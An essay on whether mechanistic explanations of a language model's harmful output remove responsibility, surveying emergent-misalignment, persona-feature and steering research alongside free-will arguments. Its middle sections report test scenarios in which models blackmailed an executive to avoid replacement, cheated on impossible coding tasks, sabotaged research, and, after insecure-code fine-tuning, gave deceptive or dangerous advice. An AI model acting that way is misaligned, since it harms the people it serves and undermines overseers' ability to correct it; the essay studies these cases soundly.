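# Whether mechanistic explanations of an AI model's behaviour undermine responsibility for it

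## What is meant by responsibility and by a mechanistic explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and people use it as a chatbot or an assistant. Some of its answers do harm. Until recently, nobody could say much about why a model gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such programs, can now say more. Philosophers have long asked whether a full account of what produced a person's harmful act leaves any room for blame, and this research raises the same question about AI models.

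In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot whether two cleaning products can go in the same bucket. The chatbot says they can, and the fumes put her in hospital. Researchers examine the model and find a feature for joke advice, where a feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that represents a recognisable concept. When they remove the feature's activity and ask the same question again, the model gives a warning instead. They then trace the feature to a few hundred posts from a humour forum in the training data. At a meeting about the incident, somebody argues that nobody is to blame, because the model only did what its features made it do, the features came from the data, and no person wrote the answer.

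The speaker may be right about the model but wrong about the company. Either way, the conclusion does not follow from the researchers' findings without further premises, which are easy to miss because of the word "responsible".

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) require only that an actor be a cause of an event, not the sole or main cause. An actor passes this test if its contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the event. A person can be causally responsible without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. A toddler who pulls down a lamp is another example. In the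 bucket case, the forum posts, the feature, the woman's question and the company's decision to release the model all pass the test.

The next two kinds of responsibility are moral. An agent has attributability for an act if it expresses what the agent values or aims at, and accountability if others may fairly blame or sanction the agent for it. The philosopher Gary Watson drew this distinction in reply to Susan Wolf, whose best-known example is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be the same sort of sadistic tyrant and is glad of it. JoJo's cruelty expresses his values, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Similarly, a ten-year-old who sneers at a classmate's accent, as his parents do at home, shows whom he looks down on, but most adults would go easier on him than on his parents. Attributionists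 such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith disagree, and hold that an agent can be blamed for any act that expresses the agent's own judgement, however the agent came by that judgement.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. A person can be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong herself, while a man who stays in bed after promising to help a friend move house deserves blame but is not legally liable. Porter and colleagues describe a case in which too few parties were held liable. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

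Porter and colleagues argue that causation is necessary but not sufficient for both attributability and liability. People find this hard to keep in mind. NHS England advises people investigating patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers strongly associate it with blame. The speaker at the meeting makes the opposite inference, from "we have found the cause" to "there is no one to blame".

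### When blame is fair

Most philosophers put two conditions on blame. The control condition requires that the agent had the right sort of control over the act, so an agent who was forced or coerced does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, such things as what the act was and what might come of it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example in which John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John caused the injury without knowing what he was doing.

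John's ignorance excuses him only if he is not to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* entry compares two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood. One skipped the chart because she was hurrying to a game of golf. The other read the chart, but the laboratory had made a rare mistake. Neither knew the blood was the wrong type, but only the second doctor has a good defence. The knowledge condition concerns what the agent knew or should have known when acting. A discovery six months later can reveal this but cannot change it.

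John has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame a normally responsible agent for one particular act. A toddler has an exemption, which is a reason not to treat something as a responsible agent at all. The distinction goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", and the two labels are Watson's. Strawson thought that we take an altogether different attitude to the exempt and regard them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", the last of which is what developers do to models.

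Most philosophers who write about AI think that present systems are exempt from responsibility. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg 2026) reports the majority view that these systems lack freedom, higher-level intentionality (roughly, thoughts about thoughts) and the ability to act on reasons. Porter and colleagues give a different reason, that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. The encyclopedia's entry on empirical approaches is more open to the idea that AI systems could be responsible, since a program that flexibly pursues goals using what it knows about its situation might, on the face of it, meet both the control and knowledge conditions. But nobody thinks that a program that plays Space Invaders deserves praise for saving the Earth, so responsibility must require something more. Candidates include long-term plans,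 a moral sense, consciousness and some say over one's own aims.

If the majority is right, the discovery of the joke feature does not reduce the model's responsibility, because the model had none. The inference still matters, because the grounds for exempting models are partly claims about how they work, which a mechanistic explanation might support or undermine.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, so that only one future is possible. Incompatibilism is the view that nobody could be responsible for anything if determinism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons for holding it: a determined agent could not have done otherwise, and is not the ultimate source of what she does. Compatibilism is the view that responsibility is possible even if determinism is true. The dispute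 developed as one about human beings, but whatever settles it for them will be relevant to machines too.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives the actual next tokens a little more probability. Developers then train the model further, using example conversations or scores for better and worse answers, to turn it from a predictor of text into an assistant. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. When the woman types her question, the weights are normally fixed.

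To answer her, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

The number T is the temperature. A low T puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Developers can also have it always take the top-scoring token, or draw only from the k most probable tokens or from the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold.

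A model can give different answers to the same question unless the program always picks the most probable token. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this variation amounts to choice, because randomness brings indeterminacy and an author needs more than that. This seems right, since a random draw at the last step gives the model no control that it would otherwise lack. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, a common form of further training in which the model samples whole answers and the training process adjusts the weights according to each answer's score.

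Researchers can explain the bucket answer in three ways. They can cite the model's internal parts, in this case the joke feature and whatever it acted on. They can cite the training data, in this case the posts from the humour forum. Or they can cite what the training procedure rewarded, in what order and for how long, to explain why a few hundred jokes influenced the model more than thousands of serious safety leaflets did.

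Only the account by internal parts is a mechanistic explanation in the strict sense, which explains a system's behaviour in terms of its parts, what they do and how they are organised. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers seek this kind of explanation. The parts they look for are features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of a model's computation. Researchers check their findings by steering, adding or removing a feature's activity to see whether the output changes.

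Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a given output more likely. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the same mathematical problem as attributing an output to the model's internal components. Both use a function that assigns scores to the training examples or components for a given output. *ExPLAIND* (2025) includes the training process in the same analysis.

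The two explanations cover different things, even if they share the same mathematics. A balloon expands because somebody warmed it, and also because its molecules move faster and strike the rubber harder. The warming is part of the balloon's history and the molecules are part of its inner workings, and a person can know either without knowing the other. An account of the joke feature describes the model's inner workings, so it bears on whether anything resembling reasoning lay behind the answer, while an account of the forum posts describes the model's history and bears on who or what put the tendency there.

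A mechanism need not be deterministic, since it can have probabilistic parts. A mechanism at one level also does not make the levels above it any less real. Williams and colleagues stress that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts, so explaining a model's behaviour in terms of features does not by itself refute an explanation in terms of aims.

The word "responsible" can also mislead, because it has a purely causal sense. Philosophers of science define a mechanism as organised parts that are "responsible for" a phenomenon, meaning only that the parts produce or underlie it. A researcher who reports that the joke feature was responsible for the answer is using the word in this sense. A listener can easily take this to mean that the feature is to blame instead of the model and, since it makes no sense to blame a feature, conclude that nothing is to blame.

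### The inference from "fully explained" to "not responsible"

Written out, the remark at the meeting becomes an argument.

1. The harmful output has a complete mechanistic explanation, and an account of the training explains how the parts it mentions came to be there.
2. Whenever an output has such an explanation, a certain condition C holds of it.
3. Whenever C holds of an act, whoever or whatever performed the act is not responsible for it.
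4. So the model is not responsible for the output.
5. If the model is not responsible, nobody is.
6. So nobody is responsible.

"Responsible" here means accountable, since the speaker wants to rule out blame. The speaker never says what C is, and there are four plausible candidates.

The obvious candidate is causation, meaning that earlier causes fully account for the output. Premise 2 then needs almost no defence, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3, which would also excuse every human being whose acts have complete causes.

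If C is read as displacement of reasons, it means that the model's beliefs, aims and reasoning, or whatever plays their part in it, had no role in producing the output. Philosophers call this bypassing. Premise 3 is then hard to dispute, because nobody blames a patient whose knee jerks when a doctor taps it. Premise 2 is the doubtful step, because a feature might be the form that an aim takes inside a model rather than something that displaces it.

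A third possible reason to deny responsibility is lack of capacity, meaning that whatever produced the output cannot recognise reasons and act differently when they change. This would exempt the model from responsibility altogether, whereas bypassing would only excuse it for one answer. Whether the model lacks this capacity also depends on what the explanation contains. Researchers might find machinery that does not respond to reasons, or machinery that tracks them quite well, so having an explanation does not by itself settle the question. Keshet makes an argument of this kind, holding that responsibility requires commitments, that commitments require states which mean something to the system itself and an ability to take one's acts as one's own, and that language models have neither. Keshet objects that a model's behaviour is governed by statistical correlations rather than by responsiveness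 to reasons, and does not dispute compatibilism. But "it computes probabilities for the next token" describes only the form of the output at each step, not the computation that sets the probabilities, which a mechanistic explanation is supposed to reveal.

The last argument against the model's responsibility is that somebody else designed its character, as the makers of the Space Invaders program gave it the single aim of winning. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from the history of the model's training rather than from its inner workings.

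The same sense of "mechanistic explanation" has to support both premise 2 and premise 3. The argument sounds stronger than it is when a speaker switches senses between premises, relying on causation to make premise 2 look obvious and on the example of a knee-jerk reflex to do the same for premise 3.

Premise 1 is an idealisation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that a precise causal explanation of why a model produced a particular string of tokens is practically impossible. It identifies this as one source of a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for a responsible party but nobody can find one. In experiments, researchers have traced some harmful outputs partway back to features and training examples. It would be odd to hold both that lacking an explanation removes blame and that having one does too, because the explanation would then make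 no difference.

Premise 5 concerns the developer, and nothing in premises 1 to 4 supports it. Keshet, who denies that models are responsible, concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Porter and colleagues likewise hold that an inquiry into liability or moral responsibility cannot stop at the AI system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that saying "the AI decided" can help companies evade blame.

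Whether the company in the bucket case is to blame depends on its own control and knowledge. The relevant facts are whether its staff chose the forum posts or failed to notice them, what tests they ran, and what they could reasonably have foreseen before release. Discovering the joke feature may count against the company if a routine check would have found it, and may help the company if no method available at the time could have. The people involved may also differ in how much they are to blame. An engineer who included the forum in good faith has a better defence than a manager who cut the safety review short to meet a launch date.

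## What explanations of harmful outputs have shown so far

In real investigations, researchers follow the same steps as in the bucket case, but they usually find several relevant features, and removing one does not always stop the harmful answers.

### Finding features and circuits

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Researchers have generally assumed that any single number in the list mixes unrelated concepts, so they look for directions instead, meaning particular combinations of the numbers. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

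h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Training brings the sum close to h while keeping almost all of the aᵢ at zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the name is a guess. A feature that is active on jokes about bleach might represent humour or housework, and researchers would have to test it on other jokes and on other passages about bleach to find out.

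A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers need a way to pick out the ones that matter. If some piece of training changed the model's behaviour, they can put the same questions to the model from before and after that training, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose. This is called model diffing. A high rank shows only that the feature and the behaviour changed together. To find out whether the feature causes the behaviour, researchers steer the model, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while it runs:

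h′ = h + αdᵢ

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Researchers can also delete the direction. If adding the feature makes a normal model misbehave, and subtracting it makes a misbehaving model stop, then the feature is what philosophers call a difference-making cause, a factor whose presence or absence, in similar circumstances, determines whether the effect occurs.

Any large enough change to a model's activations alters what it writes, so steering experiments need controls. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Deleting one direction from the model's activations cut the blackmail rate from 67% to zero, but the experimenter found that the outputs had become gibberish. Careful researchers therefore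 check that the steered model still writes coherently, and they compare the effect of the chosen direction with that of random directions of the same size.

Researchers can trace a circuit, which shows how the parts work together, by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copying one component's activity from one run into the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. In the bucket case, they might compare the woman's question with the same question about soap and water to find the components that respond to the danger. They could then check whether the joke feature stops those components from influencing the answer. They can repeat this for many components to map which parts feed into which.

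### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT at the time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Each of their 6,000 examples was a request for help with Python code, followed by an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in the examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

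The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained only code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples is now called emergent misalignment.

Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions that they had selected, and in 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was coherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment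 with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics find this test unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of cut-offs. It also cites a later study with the same set-up, in which the grader agreed with each of two human annotators on more than 90% of answers.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises results from two comparison models that did not go wrong in this way. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but in examples where users asked for the flaws for teaching purposes, such as a computer security class. So insecure code alone cannot explain the effect, and the likely explanation is what the code implied about whoever wrote it. Similarly, an apprentice who sees an electrician wire a customer's socket dangerously and say nothing may conclude that the electrician is careless or dishonest, but would not conclude this from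 seeing the same wiring done in class as a warning.

The teaching version was less harmless than it first looked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on it still wrote insecure code, and that they gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt began by mentioning a cybersecurity class. Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of hidden effect in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. In Nadaf's tests on a much smaller open model, the teaching version did not reduce misaligned answers, which made up 1.8% to 5.2% of answers after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The control is good evidence about how GPT-4o behaves on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence about language models in general.

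The main effect has held up better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six tests. The largest rise was 23 percentage points, on deception. It also cites an earlier team that found no effect in the open model Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in two OpenAI models and two large Qwen models after they were trained on insecure code.

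### The persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, made the model broadly misaligned, as training on bad code had. After training on bad advice about cars, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

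The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one. Ten features stood out, several of them related to sarcasm. The one with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding this feature to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer. The team kept all steering weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

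Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to write bad code strengthens the features of a character who would write such code, because this is an efficient way to fit the examples. In their explanation, these features come from pretraining, when the model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones, and they also affect its answers about money, politics and medicine. The written reasoning of some models supports this. After OpenAI rewarded a version of its o3-mini model for insecure code, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" before answering.

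Training the misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model's answers still looked normal.

Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the reversal is thorough. Retraining can leave the mechanism in place and change only when it operates. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers again when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code. Mixing good and bad examples in training had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers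 less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the Python prompt.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature search on four open models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Random features almost never had this effect. However, only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant did anything when the team added them, and in two of the models, subtracting the feature that was best at producing misalignment did not reliably remove it. A feature that can produce harmful answers did not necessarily produce the ones under investigation, so subtracting it from the misaligned model is a more informative test than adding it.

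Before any harmful training, Nadaf had an open model read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted the directions in which its activations differed. Deleting those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions left the rate at 27.5%. So the misalignment could not develop without structure that the model had before the harmful training. But the treated model did not give the narrow bad advice in its training examples either. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, rather than a tendency to act like one.

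### A rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, concluding that fine-tuning spreads a habit to similar prompts rather than switching the model to an evil persona. They averaged the original model's activations over the harmful training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. When the team told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were.

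The form of the training examples also affected the rate of misaligned answers, which fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote insecure code as ordinary advice, or bad medical advice as code. In one open model, the internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers was much the same after training on bad medical advice as after training on bad financial advice, but it was unrelated to the direction after training on insecure code. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made its answers worse.

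These results count against a single evil persona behind every case, but they do not rule out personas altogether. Distance predicts which prompts will draw harmful answers, but does not explain what happens inside the model when they do. Similarly, if a man with a bad temper loses it mainly at work, a situation's resemblance to his office will predict his outbursts without explaining them. The results of Dubiński and colleagues, in which cues from the training data bring the misbehaviour back, fit either account. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that different training sets activated different mixtures of persona features, and that no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be,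 or whether it can explain all of the model's behaviour.

### Desperation and blackmail

Models can also make harmful choices without deliberately bad training data. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines such choices in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and recorded the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. They then had it play an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

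An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. Moderate anger also raised it, but with a large amount of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, desperation also increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so reading the text alone would not have revealed the cause. Anthropic adds that the released version rarely blackmails anyone, and that these results don't show whether the model feels anything. They also don't settle whether a pattern like "desperate" should count as one of the model's reasons or as something that displaces them.

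The Gemma experiment on LessWrong is a small outside check. Pushing the model towards calm lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to 13%, and pushing it towards desperation raised the rate to 80%. Each figure comes from 15 to 20 runs. The experimenter was about 80% confident that the effect was real, but only about 50% confident that emotion was the right way to interpret it.

The same experiment shows that finding internal activity that predicts a model's behaviour is not enough to identify the cause. By the end of the model's reasoning, the experimenter could use a different direction to tell a run that would end in blackmail from one that would not, with about 74% accuracy in paired comparisons. But subtracting that direction hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The direction that predicted the choice was about 75% aligned with the one that controlled it, and the experimenter could not fully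 explain why only one of them controlled the choice.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

To explain how a model came to have such features, researchers have to connect its answers to the training data. The most direct method would be to remove a training example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

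Let z be a training example, L(z) the model's error on it, and y the output that researchers want to explain. The influence of z on y is

I(z, y) = −∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇ is the small change to the weights that would raise a quantity fastest. So ∇log p(y) is the change that would most increase the probability of the output, and −∇L(z) is the change that would most reduce the error on the training example. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning the example also made the output more likely, and the score is positive. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error rises as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the weights can move without harming the model's performance on everything else.

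In the bucket case, high scores for the humour posts would support the claim that they led to the bad advice. But the scores are estimates, because H has a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion weights, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error. It describes the effect of counting one example slightly more or less, so it predicts less reliably what would have happened if the company had left out the whole forum.

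Vetter and colleagues used a simpler method. They ran a million web pages through each model and read the ones that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. Many described villains, domination or abuse, and others were merely sarcastic. This is a correlation, and the pages came from an open collection used in place of the models' training data, which is not public. When the team fine-tuned models on the pages themselves, the models became more incoherent than misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same pages caused more misalignment, with up to 10.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages. The subject matter therefore contributes to the effect, but nobody can yet show that a particular page caused a particular answer.

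Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the training and observing the effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, which Anthropic ran after its Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in test scenarios. The researchers considered three possible causes: the behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, the conduct might have spread from other training such as coding, or the safety training might have left a gap. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misconduct across three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

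Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. The team then tried conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, and got the same improvement from a small fraction of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

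Kutasov and colleagues now think that a gap in the safety training largely caused the model's behaviour. The training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios required the model to act on its own using software tools. They hypothesise that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its pretraining data, including science fiction. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

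The success of a remedy does not by itself identify the original cause, since aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that misconduct kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which would not be expected if that training had been rewarding it. This makes the gap the most plausible of the three explanations. The team has not shown which internal parts changed, and acknowledges that it has no complete mechanistic explanation for several of its results.

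### How complete the explanations are

The speaker at the meeting about the bucket case assumed a complete mechanistic explanation, which this research does not provide. When Nadaf deleted the reckless-speaker directions from an already misaligned model, only about a third of the misaligned answers went away. The rest may have come from other parts of the model, or the deletion may have been too weak. Wang and colleagues say they understand little about how their features combine to produce behaviour, and that finding out may require tracing circuits. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces a model's activations only approximately, and whatever it leaves out may affect the model's answer.

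Most of these results also measure how often a model gives harmful answers rather than explain why it gave a particular one. Betley and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaves after training on insecure code. If the model tells one user to take a dangerous dose of a drug, that figure does not explain why this user got a harmful answer when most people who asked something similar did not. Part of the reason may be that the model's tokens are sampled at random. Doctors face a similar problem when they know that smoking causes lung cancer and have to say what caused it in one patient. Steering the model on the exact prompt would help by showing how much the probability of that answer depended on the feature.

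Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever fully explain a large model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, listed basic difficulties that remained in early 2025. Late that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to recover everything a model computes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for methods that researchers can test on practical tasks with today's models, and cited work at Anthropic in which simple steering had done better than more complex techniques. The team's decision was about priorities and does not prove that full explanation is impossible.

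In 2026 Li and colleagues raised the more basic objection that explanations by features depend on researchers' subjective choices and on particular training sets, so an explanation of one misaligned model may not apply to another. Their own results support this for the direction behind insecure code. Wang and colleagues had been more optimistic about sparse autoencoders because the same few features recurred across their experiments. Both can be right, since Wang and colleagues compared versions of one model, while Li and colleagues compared several models and forms of data.

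An explanation can be useful before it is complete. Researchers have established that training a model on insecure code can make it broadly harmful and that persona features are among the causes, and they can make the harmful answers rarer by subtracting features or changing the training. These findings do not establish who is responsible for the harmful answers. None of the experiments examined whether the model could have recognised a reason to answer differently, or what its developers should have known before they released it.

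## Whether being fully caused is an excuse

The speaker at the meeting could argue from causation alone, without mentioning the joke feature or the forum posts. On this argument, something caused the chatbot's answer, something earlier caused that, and nobody deserves blame for what earlier causes made inevitable. In this simple form it sounds like a weak excuse, because a burglar could use it too. But philosophers have developed two careful versions of the argument, and after decades of debate they still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with them.

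### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (1975) describes a judge who can stop an execution by raising his right hand at a certain time. Nobody is threatening him, he is neither ill nor drugged, and after thinking it over calmly he keeps his hand down. Van Inwagen leaves open whether determinism is true, but argues that if it is, the judge could not have raised his hand.

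Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some time before the judge was born, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics together.

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together logically imply P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ and L imply P, he could have made the combination of P₀ and L false.
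5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made L false.
6. He could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 5 relies on P₀ describing only what happened before the judge's birth. He can do nothing about that, so he could make the conjunction of P₀ and L false only by making L false. Van Inwagen defends step 6 by imagining a physicist who could build a machine that would send protons at twice the speed of light. Even if the physicist never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" is not a law, because nobody can break a real law. The same steps apply to any agent and any act the agent did not perform, so if a chatbot counts as an agent, they apply to the warning it failed to give.

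Van Inwagen later restated the argument with a rule that philosophers call Beta. Here Np means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it:

From Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, nobody has a choice about the fact that the past and the laws together lead to everything people do. Applying Beta twice then implies that nobody has a choice about anything they do.

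According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, McKay and Johnson found a flaw in this rule, Beta, in 1996. Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. If Beta were valid, nobody would have had a choice about the coin's landing neither way, but somebody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the point and repaired the argument. On his new definition, people lack a choice about something only if nothing they could have done might have made it false. *How to Make Beta Better* uses a logic of "if" statements to argue that the repaired version is valid.

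The argument is valid, but David Lewis questions its premises by asking what it would mean for the judge to make a law false. The actual past and laws led to the judge keeping his hand down, so if he had raised it, something in the past or the laws would have been slightly different. But that doesn't mean raising his hand would have caused the difference. Similarly, if there were milk on the doorstep this morning, the milkman would have come, but the milk would not have made him come. A compatibilist therefore only needs to claim that the judge was able to do something he would have done only if the past or the laws had been slightly different. Compatibilists don't have to make the absurd claim that he could have broken a law of physics by lifting his arm.

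According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this reply defeats the attempt to show that compatibilists are committed to an absurdity, though incompatibilists can still reasonably doubt that anybody has even the modest ability. That seems fair. The remaining dispute is about the meaning of "could have", and learning more about the causes of one particular act, whether the judge's or a chatbot's, won't settle it.

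### The regress argument

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that true moral responsibility is impossible whether or not determinism is true. By true responsibility he means the kind that could make it just to reward some people in heaven and torment others in hell, an idea a person can understand without believing in either place.

1. What people do on purpose depends on what they are like mentally, for example on what they want and value.
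2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for what they are like, at least in some important respects.
3. For that, they must have deliberately made themselves like that.
4. Nobody can do so without already having some values and preferences to choose by.
5. They must then be truly responsible for those values too, which means that they chose them by still earlier ones, and so on without end.
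6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people can change. A man with a violent temper may go to classes and learn to control it. But he went because he already minded frightening his children, and if he had taught himself to mind, some earlier concern led him to do that. If a random event in his brain had instead tipped him into signing up, he would deserve no more credit for that event than for his genes.

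A language model did not choose its training data, so the argument applies well to it. But the argument applies equally well to the model's developers, so it cannot show that models are less responsible than people.

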